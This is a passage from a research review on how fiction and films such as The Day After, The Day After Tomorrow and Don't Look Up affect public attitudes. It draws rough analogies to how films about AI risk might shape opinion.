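Participants don't seem to have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Near the end, Jones and Paris asked them what they thought the study was for. Of 973 people, two guessed a hypothesis and another 52 came close. Participants answered the questions about their views in the same session as the story, so these experiments cannot show how long the change lasted.

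### Climate stories, a month later

*Environmental Literature as Persuasion* (Schneider-Mayerson, Gustafson and colleagues, 2020) tested the effects of climate fiction immediately after reading and a month later. One group read Paolo Bacigalupi's "The Tamarisk Hunter", set in an American Southwest ruined by drought. Another read Helen Simpson's "In-Flight Entertainment", in which a rich businessman talks to a former climate scientist on a plane. The control group read a story by David Foster Wallace, according to Literary Hub's *Does Climate Fiction Make a Difference?*

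The participants were Americans who liked reading fiction and were moderately concerned about climate change. Empirical Ecocriticism's *Article on the First Experimental Test* explains that the researchers chose them from the "Concerned" and "Cautious" groups in a Yale classification of American opinion. The results therefore provide little evidence about people who are already alarmed or who reject the idea of climate change.

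The two stories had similar effects, despite being so different. Their readers were more worried than the control group that climate change would harm them and future generations, and more convinced that it would cause droughts, poverty and refugees. They also gave the issue a higher priority. The effects were small to medium, and some were linked to how absorbed readers had felt in the story.

When the researchers questioned the same people a month later, the effects were no longer statistically significant. The experiment therefore offers no good evidence of a lasting change, though a small effect could have persisted undetected.

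Matthew Schneider-Mayerson, who led the study, told Grist that nobody should expect one brief story to permanently change a reader's outlook. He argued that novels and repeated exposure should have more lasting effects. That is plausible, and the same argument would apply to people who watch many AI films. But the experiment didn't test novels or repeated exposure, so it can't show whether he is right.

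*Climate Fiction, Real Impact* reports a test closer to ordinary viewing. Researchers randomly assigned 1,014 participants to watch or not watch an episode about climate change from *Madam Secretary*, a television drama about an American secretary of state. They measured beliefs and attitudes before the episode, straight afterwards, after three to five days and after seven to ten days. The episode strengthened belief in climate change and related attitudes. These effects tended to shrink over the following days, but many remained at the last measurement.

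### Whether effects last, fade or grow

Rahmani and colleagues report that effects declined in almost all the studies that measured the same people twice, although some lasted more than a year. The averages in the meta-analyses look more encouraging than the results for the climate stories. Rahmani and colleagues found an average effect of 0.27 when researchers measured it immediately and 0.20 when they waited between one week and two years, and the difference was not statistically significant. But comparing these averages is a less fair test of whether effects last, because they come largely from different experiments, and a researcher who plans a follow-up a year later may also use a longer or better drama.

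Oschatz and Marker found that stories had an advantage over plain messages of 0.14 straight afterwards and 0.16 later, on average about two months after people received the message. These figures measure the difference between the two kinds of message, so they don't show that the effect of the stories lasted. A story and a brochure could both lose half their influence in a month and still differ. Oschatz and Marker interpret the result as a sign that the effects of both kinds of message fade together.

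They also found that the advantage fell by 0.002 for each day of delay, which they described as close to zero. Over two months, however, that adds up to 0.12, most of the advantage. The figure is rounded and comes from only 14 studies, almost all about health, so it's too uncertain to give a reliable rate of decline, but it is a reason to doubt that the advantage is permanent.

In 2007, Markus Appel and Tobias Richter argued that the persuasive effects of fiction increase over time. This could happen because people keep thinking about the plot and characters, or because they forget to discount what they learned from fiction. Oschatz and Marker found no support for a growing advantage. An effect did grow in the pregnancy drama study described earlier, but most of the evidence suggests that a single story's influence will shrink.

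For AI films, survey results could therefore depend on when people are asked. A survey of people leaving the cinema may find a clear change in how many think AI development is unstoppable, but that change may be gone by the following month. It could still matter if it came just before an election or a vote in parliament.

### Writing oneself into the story

Many people find it hard to imagine how a distant policy could affect them. *The As-If Machine*, by Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues at the University of Michigan, tested whether writing a story about their own lives would make this easier. The researchers' software asks participants about their circumstances and writes an opening that fits them. Whenever they pause, it suggests a few words, which they can accept or ignore. Participants wrote for six or seven minutes.

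The first experiment, with 1,007 participants, was the one on science funding described at the start of the report. The second, with 894, was about attacks on satellites. The main group wrote about how such an attack would disrupt an ordinary day, for example by stopping card payments and navigation. As in the first experiment, one comparison group read a ready-made story on the same subject, and another used the software to write about something unrelated. Ashkinaze and colleagues measured how close the risk felt and what participants thought about policy.

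| Effect of writing about one's own life | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness, against the ready-made story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Closeness, against unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes, against the ready-made story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy attitudes, against unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

In both experiments, writing made the risk feel much closer. Its effect on policy attitudes was clear for satellites, compared with both the ready-made story and unrelated writing. For science funding, the effect was barely distinguishable from zero compared with the ready-made story (confidence interval 0.00 to 0.32), and the interval for the comparison with unrelated writing included zero (−0.05 to 0.24).

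People who watch a film can't write themselves into it, so the ready-made stories are the better guide to AI films. Comparing the second row of each pair in the table with the first gives a rough estimate of their effect. In the science experiment, the ready-made story increased closeness by about 0.44 (0.80 − 0.36) compared with unrelated writing, but changed policy attitudes by about −0.06 (0.10 − 0.16). In the satellite experiment, the changes were about 0.52 for closeness and 0.13 for policy attitudes. A ready-made story may therefore make a danger feel much more real while hardly changing what people want the government to do.

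Ashkinaze and colleagues think people's views on science funding were more settled. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellite security in the previous two years, and political ideology explained more of the variation in opinions about it. Participants who were less familiar with science funding also changed more. Among them, writing shifted attitudes by 0.32 compared with the ready-made story and by 0.21 compared with unrelated writing, both significant effects. Among people who knew the subject better, the effects were close to zero.

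This explanation is plausible but not proven, because the experiments also differed in other ways. The first measured policy attitudes with two questions and the second with seven, including questions about voting against politicians who cut funding. If the explanation is right, a film will have more influence on questions that viewers have not yet thought much about. Support for regulating AI may already be fairly settled among people who follow the news, but fewer of them may have considered whether China and the United States could trust each other to keep an agreement on AI.

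Comments from participants suggest another limit. About 13 per cent of the substantive complaints in the science experiment came from people who said, in effect, that they had become so interested in their own medical problem that they paid less attention to funding policy. Similarly, a film about one family and its household robot might leave viewers worried about robots in the home without making them think about who builds the robots or whether anyone could stop them being built.

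Ashkinaze and colleagues measured everything immediately after the task, so the satellite result of 0.67 could fade as the climate stories' effects did.

### Knowing that a story is invented

The most direct way to test the effect of a fiction label is to give everyone the same story and tell only some of them that it is invented. When Green and Brock did this with their murder story, the label made almost no difference. Meta-analyses offer only indirect evidence because they compare fictional stories with different, true ones. Braddock and Dillard got mixed results when they compared fiction with nonfiction. Oschatz and Marker found that fiction had a delayed advantage of 0.08 over plain messages, compared with 0.11 for nonfiction, but only four of their studies used clearly nonfictional stories.

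The dystopia experiments suggest that people can be influenced by stories they know are made up. Students who saw *The Hunger Games* were more accepting of violent protest than students who saw news reports of real protests in Thailand. The news reports also lacked a clear hero or ending, so the comparison did not test only the difference between fiction and fact. It does show that an invented story can have more influence than a true account of similar events.

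People do object to details they find unbelievable. In *The As-If Machine*, some participants rejected the 14-month wait for a specialist, and others called the satellite attack too much like doomsday. Such complaints were more common in the satellite experiment, where attitudes changed more, so implausibility did not prevent persuasion overall. Explaining which parts of *The Terminator* are wrong about real AI might therefore do more to counter its influence than reminding viewers that it is fiction, but these experiments did not test that.

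### From an effect size to national opinion

Suppose a film has an effect size of 0.16, a cautious figure that is a little above the average of 0.11 in field experiments and below the overall average of 0.24. Suppose also that, before the film, half of its viewers agree that nobody can stop the development of advanced AI.

Imagine that people's leanings on this question follow a bell curve, and that everyone above a certain point agrees. The film moves the whole curve up by 0.16 standard deviations. The share of viewers above the point is then:

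Φ(0.16) = 0.564, or about 56 per cent

Here Φ is the standard function for the area under a bell curve. Agreement rises from 50 to about 56 per cent, a net change of about 6 viewers in 100. If one adult in ten watches the film and nobody else is affected, the change in national opinion is:

0.10 × 6.4 = 0.64, or about 0.6 percentage points

In a country with 50 million adults, that is roughly 320,000 people. The same effect size would matter less if opinion were already lopsided. If 90 per cent of viewers agreed beforehand, a shift of 0.16 would raise agreement to only about 92.5 per cent, because few people would be near the dividing line.

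The estimated change in national opinion depends more on audience size than on small differences in effect size. With the average effect of 0.24, opinion would move by about 0.9 points instead of 0.6. If half of all adults watched, an effect of 0.16 would move it by 3.2 points. The calculation omits people who hear about the film from friends or the press, which would increase the total, and the fading of the effect over time, which would reduce it.

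An ordinary opinion poll could not detect a change of 0.6 points, because a poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points. A researcher comparing two separate polls would need about 100,000 people in each to have a good chance of detecting it.

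## The Day After: what a film seen by 100 million people changed

*The Day After* is the best test of whether a single film can change national opinion, because so many people watched it on one night. Overpeck puts the audience at about 100 million, including more than half of American adults, while William Adams, Ralph Crossen and colleagues more cautiously say over 80 million. By the calculation above, a film watched by half of all adults could move national opinion by about three points even if its effect on each viewer was small. Dozens of researchers tried to measure the film's effects, but their results concern nuclear war, so they apply to AI films only by analogy.

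### The film and what people expected of it

The American network ABC showed the film on 20 November 1983, during a tense period of the Cold War. The Soviet air force had shot down a Korean airliner in September, and the United States was about to station new nuclear missiles in West Germany.

The story takes place in and around Lawrence, Kansas, where missile silos stand among the farms. In the first hour, a farming family prepares for a wedding and a doctor goes to work, while news reports describe a growing crisis with the Soviet Union. Then the missiles launch and Soviet warheads arrive. A three-minute sequence shows people and animals burning or vaporising, and the rest of the film follows survivors, most of them dying of radiation sickness. According to The Nation's *It's Time to Face Up to Our Nuclear Reality*, ABC ran the final hour without commercial breaks.

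*Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter* (Powell, 2023) quotes the film's closing caption, which states that a real attack would probably be worse and that the film-makers hoped the film's images would inspire nations to find "the means to avert the fateful day". The caption doesn't name any means, and no character in the film takes a position on nuclear weapons.

The nuclear freeze movement wanted both the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Its campaigners saw the film as free publicity, and one told the *New York Times* that ABC was doing "a $7 million advertising job for our issue". Members of Physicians for Social Responsibility, an anti-nuclear group, appeared on more than 150 television programmes around the time of the broadcast. But some campaigners feared that the film would leave viewers too numb and hopeless to act.

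Supporters of nuclear deterrence feared the opposite. William Rusher, publisher of the conservative magazine *National Review*, predicted "an ignorant public hysteria". The White House drew up talking points for its appointees and for sympathetic columnists, and gave talk shows a telephone line to defence officials. Neither side seems to have considered that the film might barely change opinions on policy.

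### More thought and bleaker images

Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed more than 50 studies of public attitudes, and research on *The Day After* was her largest single source. She concluded that the film mainly made nuclear war more salient. People consistently reported thinking about it more after the broadcast, though this faded within several weeks.

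The film may not have been the main reason people thought more about nuclear war. In Schofield and Pavelchak's survey, both viewers and non-viewers reported more thoughts about it. The psychologist Stuart Oskamp and his colleagues attributed the increase to the media coverage as a whole. Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman, who interviewed the same people before and after the broadcast, found that people spent more time thinking about nuclear war if they had read newspaper articles about it or discussed it with others. This fits that explanation, but people who read and talk about nuclear war might have thought about it anyway.

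Miller and Quarles (1984), in *Dramatic Television and Agenda Setting*, tried to deal with this self-selection by asking people whether they had intended to watch. They telephoned 92 adults in Knoxville, Tennessee, before the broadcast and 232 afterwards. Viewing the film made people more likely to name nuclear issues as a main concern, but it did not change how important they thought nuclear war was compared with inflation, unemployment, crime or American military involvement abroad. The samples were small, so on a question that divided people evenly, the before-and-after comparison would probably miss any change of less than about 17 percentage points.

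The film also made people considerably more pessimistic about shelters, medical care, food supplies and the chance of rebuilding the country after a nuclear war, according to two studies Fiske cites, one by Feldman and Sigelman and one by Oskamp and colleagues. In Oskamp's study, young and politically inexperienced people were especially likely to say they had learned a lot.

The film itself seems to have had more effect than the publicity around it. Nelson and Slem (1984), in *Attitudes about Arms Control and Effects of "The Day After"*, gave 370 students the same questionnaire eight days before the broadcast and ten days after it, without telling them what the study was for. Only students who had seen the film became significantly more anxious about nuclear war and more convinced of its harmful effects, although the others had lived through the same weeks of news coverage. Schofield and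 Pavelchak's results are less clear on this point, because many of the changes they found appeared in their whole sample.

Viewers' distress may have been brief. *War of the Worlds Revisited* (Daniel, Wolff and Smith, 1987) measured the mood of 37 people immediately before and after they watched the film. Their average anxiety score rose from 41 to 55 on a scale from 20 to 80, and their depression and hostility scores also rose. Nineteen of them answered again three days later, when their average anxiety was slightly lower than before the film. The other 18 did not return the last questionnaire, and they may have been more upset or less interested.

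The study had no comparison group, but Daniel and colleagues compared their results with earlier research that used the same anxiety scale. A film about woodworking accidents had raised men's anxiety by 14 points, compared with 11 for *The Day After*. Daniel and colleagues suggest that a bandsaw accident may have seemed a more realistic danger than nuclear war, or that viewers protected themselves from the larger threat by denying it.

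*Emotional Responses to a Televised Nuclear Holocaust Film* (1986) reports a random telephone survey of parents on the night after the broadcast. The film was not very upsetting overall, but older children were more upset than younger ones. The researchers had predicted this because the idea of nuclear war is more frightening than the pictures of it. Much of what people fear about AI is also abstract, so a film that relies on frightening images may not convey it.

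### Policy preferences barely moved

Adams and colleagues tested both sides' predictions most directly, with national surveys on the evening of the broadcast. They interviewed 510 people before the film and 418 after it, asking about defence spending, a mutual freeze, unilateral disarmament, the likelihood and severity of nuclear war, and their sense of their own political efficacy. The answers showed no clear change on any of these topics, even after the researchers adjusted for age, education, sex and political party.

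The only significant change was in answers to a question about whether President Reagan or Walter Mondale, who was seeking the Democratic nomination, was more likely to preside over a nuclear war. Before the film, 47 per cent would not name either man, and afterwards 58 per cent would not. With samples of this size, chance alone would produce so large a difference less than once in a thousand times, so the change is probably real even though the survey covered several other topics. Adams and colleagues called it a "rally-round-the-flag" effect, meaning the tendency to support a leader when the country seems to be in danger. The White House had feared the opposite. But people who declined to blame Reagan for a future war did not necessarily support his policies.

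Cross and Saxe (1984) also found no change in policy preferences when they surveyed 435 randomly chosen Boston-area residents for their paper *The Day After*. Fiske lists 14 reports with this result, covering national, local and classroom samples questioned from minutes to months after the film. The 14 reports represent 11 groups of researchers, because two are articles in *Time* and the *New York Times* and two are by Schofield and Pavelchak.

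There was no wave of protest either. ABC received about 1,000 calls, roughly one for every 100,000 viewers, and they mostly supported the film. Adams and colleagues checked messages to the White House, Congress, ABC, counselling services and anti-nuclear groups, and found no sign of a new mass campaign. Some people contacted anti-nuclear organizations, but Fiske reports that most wanted information.

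*Facing nuclear reality, 35 years after "The Day After"* (2018), from the campaign group Physicians for Social Responsibility, credits the film with "a major role in shaping American public opinion about nuclear weapons". The surveys support this only if "opinion" means how people imagined a nuclear war and, for a few weeks, how much they thought about it. The organization was also closely involved at the time, and the screenwriter drew on its material.

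### How large a change the surveys could have missed

With separate samples of 510 and 418 people, the smallest change that Adams and colleagues had an 80 per cent chance of detecting, at the usual 5 per cent level of significance, was roughly:

2.8 × √[p(1 − p)(1/510 + 1/418)]

Here *p* is the share of people who agreed beforehand. According to Fiske, about 77 per cent of Americans supported a mutual freeze. With *p* at 0.77, the formula gives a threshold of 0.078, or about 8 percentage points. The table compares this threshold with the changes that two effect sizes from the previous section would produce, the cautious 0.16 and the average 0.24.

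| Share agreeing before the film | Smallest change the survey would probably detect | Change if *d* = 0.16 | Change if *d* = 0.24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9.2 points | 6.4 points | 9.5 points |
| 77% | 7.8 points | 4.6 points | 6.6 points |

In experiments, a typical story changes attitudes with an effect size of 0.16. If the film had raised support for a freeze by that much, Adams and colleagues would have had only about a 40 per cent chance of detecting it. If some of the people they interviewed afterwards had not watched the film, the effect on viewers would have had to be larger to give the same chance. Their survey therefore rules out a mass change of opinion, but not a change of three or four points.

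The other studies make even a modest effect less likely. If 11 studies each had a 40 per cent chance of detecting it, all of them would miss it only about 0.4 per cent of the time (0.6¹¹). But many of the studies were probably smaller than the national survey, and if each had only a 20 per cent chance, all 11 would miss it about 9 per cent of the time. Pooling the data would have given a more precise estimate, but Fiske only counted results. The film's effect on policy preferences was probably smaller than 0.16 and may have been zero.

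### Why frightening people did not change their policies

One of Fiske's explanations is a ceiling effect: 77 per cent of people already favoured a mutual freeze, so few were left for the film to persuade. Asking people whether they support a freeze also cannot show whether lukewarm supporters have become passionate.

This ceiling explains only part of the result. Most Americans opposed a freeze by the United States alone, so support for unilateral measures could have risen considerably, yet opposition to unilateral disarmament did not fall. People's ideas of nuclear war also changed despite the ceiling. About 70 per cent of Americans already rated their own chances of surviving one as poor, but studies still found them more pessimistic after the film.

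A better explanation is that the film did not argue for any policy. Almost everyone in the debate agreed that nuclear war would be terrible, but they disagreed about how to prevent it. In ABC's live discussion straight after the film, Secretary of State George Shultz said the film showed that nuclear war was unacceptable, and that this had been the basis of American policy for decades. An audience member asked whether everything in the film would still be possible under a freeze. It would, because a freeze would leave the existing weapons in place. Even a viewer who believed every scene had no particular reason to support a freeze, which campaigners hoped the film would promote.

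Nelson and Slem had evidence for this explanation. Before the broadcast, students' attitudes to arms control were related to how much they cared about nuclear superiority and to their beliefs about Soviet intentions, the likelihood of nuclear war and the harm it would do. The film strengthened their beliefs about harm but did not address several of the other factors, and their attitudes to arms control did not change significantly.

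Beliefs about the Soviet Union were especially important because a mutual freeze depended on both sides keeping to it. Overpeck reports that by 1982 polls showed as many as eight in ten people supporting a freeze, and about as many doubting that the Soviet Union would honour one. A film about AI might likewise convince viewers that advanced AI could kill them without changing their minds about a treaty, if their main doubt is whether China or the United States would comply. To ease that doubt, the film would probably have to address how rivals behave.

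Another reason, according to Fiske, is that people's policy preferences are hard to change. She thinks they come from social groups, lifelong values and traumatic events, and that the media mostly reinforce them. Americans had been arguing about nuclear weapons since 1945, so their views may have been as settled as those on science funding in the *As-If Machine* experiments. If this is the main reason, even a film that argued openly for a freeze would have failed to change people's minds. Studies of *The Day After* can't show whether it is the main reason, because they all tested the same film.

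Fiske found a similar pattern in research on an earlier film, *Hiroshima-Nagasaki: 1945*, a short documentary about the atomic bombings. Donald Granberg and Norma Faye studied its effects in 1970. The film made people more anxious and more aware of the issues of nuclear war, and reduced their desire to survive one, but it did not change their policy preferences. The similarity makes it less likely that the results for *The Day After* were peculiar to one television event or to the politics of 1983. It also suggests that a film about nuclear war can affect people's feelings without a huge publicity campaign. But because policy preferences did not change in either case, the comparison doesn't show whether people resisted persuasion or had simply not heard an argument for a policy.

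### Disagreement about efficacy and the likelihood of war

Fiske concluded that *The Day After* had essentially no effect on people's political efficacy or on how likely they thought nuclear war was. Adams and colleagues also found no change in either. In Schofield and Pavelchak's household survey, however, people felt less able to help prevent a nuclear war after the broadcast, and their estimates of its probability changed. Fiske had read the two researchers' earlier papers and thanked them for commenting on a draft of her review, but their full article did not appear until 1989.

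The timing of the surveys could explain some of the disagreement. Schofield and Pavelchak first questioned people before much of the publicity, while Adams and colleagues began on the evening of the broadcast. If hearing politicians, psychiatrists and campaigners argue about the film before it aired made people feel powerless, only Schofield and Pavelchak would have found a drop in efficacy. This would also explain why so many of their results applied to non-viewers.

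But changes among non-viewers do not prove that the publicity caused them. Three days after the broadcast, Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks on missiles in Europe, and more than a year passed before the two countries resumed arms negotiations. People who heard that news had good reason to feel they could do little, whether or not they had seen the film.

Non-viewers can also change in a different direction from viewers. *When Imagination Defies Television* (Steyaert, 1985) found that students who watched the film felt more negative about nuclear weapons afterwards, while non-viewers became more favourable towards nuclear warfare. One possible explanation is that the publicity made non-viewers think about the subject without the film's grim images in mind. If so, subtracting the non-viewers' change from the viewers' change would overstate the film's effect. Most other studies did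 not find this pattern.

Self-selection can also make a film seem to have changed viewers' sense of control. In *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war*, a University of Connecticut thesis, people who felt more control over political events were more likely to watch the film, but watching it had no detectable effect on attitudes or behaviour. A researcher who questioned people only after the broadcast might have concluded that the film had made viewers feel more in control.

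Most of the evidence is against the film having greatly increased the belief that nuclear war was likely. Overpeck mentions a poll reported in *Time* in which people thought nuclear war *less* likely after watching. Powell averaged national polls that asked whether nuclear war was likely or inevitable. The share who thought so was 40 per cent in 1982, 39 per cent in 1983 and 22.5 per cent in 1991. These averages show no lasting rise after the film, but they cannot isolate its effect, because they combine questions about different periods and the 1983 figure covers the whole year, while the film was shown in late November.

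Few films can have given so many people such a vivid picture of a disaster as The Day After, yet most researchers found that viewers did not think nuclear war was more likely after seeing it. This is hard to reconcile with the theory that people judge an event's likelihood by how easily they can picture it. Viewers may have judged how bad a nuclear war would be separately from how likely it was. A film about AI could likewise make a catastrophe easier to imagine without convincing viewers that it is more likely.

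### What set anti-nuclear activists apart

If Schofield and Pavelchak are right that efficacy fell, the film may have weakened one of the attitudes campaigners most needed. Fiske found that anti-nuclear activists held only somewhat stronger views on nuclear weapons than other Americans. The larger differences were that activists thought about nuclear war often and in concrete detail, and believed that citizens acting together could help prevent it. They also tended to have friends, relatives or role models who supported their activism.

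Activists believed that nuclear war could be prevented, but they did not expect to survive one. Survivalists, who built shelters and stored food, thought people could survive a nuclear war but not prevent it. Both groups thought about the danger a great deal, but their different beliefs about what anyone could do led them to act differently. Making people think about a danger may therefore lead some of them to prepare for it privately instead of campaigning against it.

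These comparisons do not show that a sense of efficacy turns people into activists, because someone who joins a campaign and sees it win a local vote may become more confident. Efficacy also doesn't seem essential for wanting to act. Schofield and Pavelchak found that people were more likely to intend to join anti-nuclear activities after the broadcast, especially if they had watched it, even though efficacy had fallen in the sample as a whole. Fiske's account of salience may explain this, since people are more likely to act on views they already hold when an issue is on their minds. If so, the intention would probably weaken as they stopped thinking about nuclear war.

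Powell describes a study by Greg Diamond and Jared Bachman that distinguished two reactions to the nuclear threat among American high-school seniors. "Nuclear concern" meant worrying about the threat often, and was associated with interest in government and willingness to take part in politics. "Nuclear despair" meant expecting annihilation, and was associated with less of both. The two reactions were unrelated, so a questionnaire that combined them into one measure of fear would have grouped the students most inclined to act with those least inclined.

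The discussion that followed *The Day After* gave viewers little help in acting on their worry. The host, Ted Koppel, asked Shultz whether American citizens could do anything. Shultz suggested that they support the president's policies, and avoided the question when Koppel asked what else they could do. Fiske advised campaigners to pair any frightening message with an action that ordinary people could take and would expect to work.

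The Connecticut thesis includes an experiment with messages meant to arouse fear about nuclear arms, provide information or strengthen people's sense of efficacy. Arousing fear increased political activism among women and reduced it among men.

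## Studies of other films with mass audiences

*The Day After* made nuclear war more vivid to viewers but hardly changed what they wanted governments to do. Researchers have also studied audiences for films about climate change, a Soviet occupation, the Kennedy assassination and the Ku Klux Klan. Several of these films took sides more openly than *The Day After* did.

### *The Day After Tomorrow*

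In Roland Emmerich's 2004 film *The Day After Tomorrow*, fresh water pours into the North Atlantic, shuts down the current that warms it, and brings on an ice age within days. In an article named after the film, Leiserowitz describes three national surveys of Americans, conducted one week before the film's release, three weeks after and four months after.

He found that 83 per cent of people who had seen the film were concerned about global warming, compared with 72 per cent of those who had not. More than 80 per cent of viewers expected warming to cause more intense weather in the next 50 years, compared with 72 per cent of non-viewers. Viewers were also more likely to believe the film's premise that warming could shut down the Gulf Stream or start an ice age. They were more supportive of climate policy and more willing to change their habits, and the film seemed to affect how they intended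 to vote.

Leiserowitz adjusted for demographic and political differences between viewers and non-viewers, but people already worried about the climate may still have been more likely to see the film. If the film caused the whole gap between 72 and 83 per cent, its effect size would be about 0.37, well above the average of 0.24 found in experiments with screen and audio stories. An effect of 0.24 would have raised concern from 72 to about 79 per cent. Some of the gap therefore probably existed before anyone saw the film.

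The first survey, taken only a week before the film's release, may also have missed the early effects of publicity. Philip Solomon Hart and Leiserowitz found from traffic to six websites about global warming that public interest rose from ten days before the release until 19 days after it.

Leiserowitz concludes that a film can have social impact "at scale". About a tenth of Americans saw the film he studied, so even if it caused the entire 11-point gap, it would have raised national concern by only about one point.

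*Does tomorrow ever come?* (Lowe, Brown and colleagues, 2006), a British study, compared the same people before and after the film, rather than viewers with non-viewers. Researchers approached people who had just bought tickets at a Norwich cinema, and gave them a questionnaire before the film and an almost identical one afterwards. Of 404 people, 301 completed both. Only 5 per cent said they had come because they were interested in climate or environmental films, while 74 per cent had liked the trailer. If American audiences were similar, fewer of Leiserowitz's viewers chose the film out of concern for the climate than one might suspect.

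Average concern about climate change rose from 4.20 to 4.39 on a five-point scale, an effect size of about 0.2. About 26 per cent of people became more concerned, 12 per cent became less concerned and the rest gave the same answer. Concern about radioactive waste and the loss of species also rose, although the film is about neither. Concern about terrorism, AIDS and poverty did not change significantly.

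Yet the same people came out thinking they were less likely to experience climate change in their lifetimes. Their average rating fell from 5.55 to 5.32 on a scale from 1 ("absolutely impossible") to 8 ("absolutely certain"). Lowe and colleagues think viewers dismissed the extreme events as science fiction. In discussion groups a month later, one participant scoffed at the idea that the world could freeze in a day, and another complained of not knowing "where the truth ended and Hollywood started".

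This result may not contradict the American one, because the questions in the two studies were different. A person can expect fiercer storms within 50 years and still doubt that climate change will affect her personally. The American study also compared viewers with non-viewers. If people who already believed in the danger were more likely to see the film, viewers could have been more convinced than non-viewers even if the film had slightly weakened their belief. The Norwich study can't settle whether the film had that effect, because it had no comparison group and its participants answered the same questions twice, about two hours apart. An AI film in which a machine conquers the world overnight might likewise make viewers more worried about AI but less inclined to think a disaster is likely.

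The discussion groups had only 11 participants, but their comments suggest how the worry faded. One woman said the film had made her think for a while, until daily life took over. Another participant had started recycling more.

*Double Impact* (Reusswig, Schwarzkopf and Polenz, 2004) surveyed cinema-goers in six German cities before and after the film, and again later by telephone. Many climate scientists had been sceptical about the film, and some expected a backlash. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's news release about the results, *Climate change à la Hollywood*, was more positive, crediting the film and the publicity around it with a "mini boom" in attention to the climate, including among people who had shown little interest before. Cinema-goers also became more aware of how complex and vulnerable the climate is, whereas many viewers in Norwich were left unsure what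 was true. But because the boom depended on interviews and press coverage, it is not evidence of the film's effect on its own.

### *Don't Look Up*

*Don't Look Up*, a satire released on Netflix in December 2021, follows two astronomers who discover a comet heading for Earth and cannot get politicians or television presenters to take it seriously. Netflix subscribers streamed it for about 150 million hours in one week. Its makers meant the comet to stand for climate change, so the film could affect climate views only if viewers made that connection.

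Two surveys gave different impressions of the effect of *Don't Look Up*. Merry and Payne's *Narrative Transportation and the Persuasive Power of the Film Don't Look Up* used a nationally representative survey of 2,045 people from April and May 2022. Viewers who were deeply absorbed in the film held stronger pro-environmental attitudes, whether Democrats or Republicans. Marshall and Lu's *Did Don't Look Up cause more people to look up?* drew on more than 2,700 responses to a national survey for Potential Energy, a climate marketing group. It reported that the film made Democrats 1 per cent more supportive of immediate government action on the climate and independents 9 per cent more supportive, but Republicans 15 per cent less supportive.

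Both results could be right. Republicans who found the film smug would probably not have been absorbed in it, so they could have turned against climate action while absorbed Republicans remained more supportive. A link between absorption and support is also weak evidence that the film caused the support, because people who already care about the climate have more reason to enjoy a film that mocks those who don't.

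The party figures need similar caution. If, for example, 900 of the respondents were Republicans and 300 of those had watched the film, the gap between Republican viewers and non-viewers would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. A 15-point gap would be too large to blame on chance, but it could still come from self-selection. The 1 per cent change among Democrats is effectively zero.

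### Films that took sides

*Amerika*, a miniseries that ABC broadcast in February 1987, imagined the United States under Soviet occupation. Hackett's *The Campaign Against 'Amerika'* traces the controversy over it to *The Day After*, which conservatives had denounced as a boost for Soviet propaganda. The complaints about *Amerika* came from the other side of the political divide. The United Nations also objected, because the occupying troops in the miniseries travelled under a UN flag.

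William Adams, who had also surveyed the public about *The Day After*, polled people before and after the series. The Ethics and Public Policy Center, a conservative research institute in Washington, reported that 49 per cent of his sample thought beforehand that the UN was doing a good job, as did 50 per cent of the viewers he questioned again afterwards (EPPC, 1987). The share who thought the United States spent too much on its military went from 45 to 42 per cent, while the share who thought it spent too little stayed at 15 per cent.

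The hostile portrait of the UN thus seems not to have lowered the audience's opinion of it. But the first figures cover Adams's whole sample and the later ones cover only people who had watched, so the comparison could hide a small change if viewers and non-viewers began with different opinions. The audience also shrank, from 38 per cent of television viewers on the first night to 28 per cent on the fourth, according to the Harvard Crimson's *Back in the USSA*. The series lasted 14 and a half hours, and many people who watched only part of it can't have absorbed much of its argument.

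The psychologists Lisa Butler, Cheryl Koopman and Philip Zimbardo questioned people before and after they saw *JFK*, Oliver Stone's drama about a conspiracy to kill President Kennedy. As mentioned at the start of the report, viewers' intentions to vote or give money to a campaign weakened after the film. Their anger also doubled, according to Nonprofit Quarterly's *Liberals and the Movies*. The researchers attributed the weaker intentions to a feeling of helplessness, which viewers may have felt because the film shows powerful people getting away with murder. The study's main weakness is that a before-and-after comparison cannot show whether another long, grim film would have had the same effect. Some viewers may also have voted despite reporting a weaker intention to do so.

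Other films have made people think better of the government. LSE's *Films can have a major influence on how people view government* (2015) describes a study of audiences for *Argo* and *Zero Dark Thirty*, both about American intelligence officers. The share of viewers who said they trusted the government just about always or most of the time rose from 51 per cent before the film to 60 per cent after it. Between a fifth and a quarter of viewers changed their opinions, but this share is a poor guide to a film's influence because some people give a different answer whenever a researcher asks them twice. In Norwich, nearly two-fifths of people changed their answer about climate concern, and a third of those moved in the opposite direction to the average.

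Policy preferences changed most clearly after viewings of *Just Mercy* (2019), a true story about a man on death row for a murder he did not commit. The German broadcaster DW reports that viewers afterwards showed more empathy towards men who had been in jail and more support for criminal justice reform. Empathy rose among viewers on both the left and the right. However, these viewers were study participants, and a cinema audience would have included fewer people unsympathetic to the subject.

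### *The Birth of a Nation*

All these studies have trouble separating a film's effect from the kind of people who watch it or from other events at the time. The economist Desmond Ang (2023) addressed both problems by using the slow distribution of *The Birth of a Nation*, a three-hour silent film from 1915 that portrays Black Americans as predators and the Ku Klux Klan as heroes. The film needed a full orchestra and special equipment, so companies took it from town to town for almost five years. Ang used newspaper advertisements and a trade magazine to work out when it first reached each of 621 counties.

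His first method extends the subtraction of viewers minus non-viewers to hundreds of places and dates. For each week from 1913 to 1922, he recorded whether a lynching took place in each county, then divided the likelihood into three parts:

chance of a lynching = the county's usual level + the state's level that week + the effect of the film's arrival

As in the simpler subtraction, the first two parts remove lasting differences and shared trends. If the film had no effect, the remainder should not change when the film arrives. Ang compared whole counties, not ticket-buyers with their neighbours, so individuals' choices about whether to buy a ticket cannot produce the result. Some other local event that tended to coincide with the film could still produce it.

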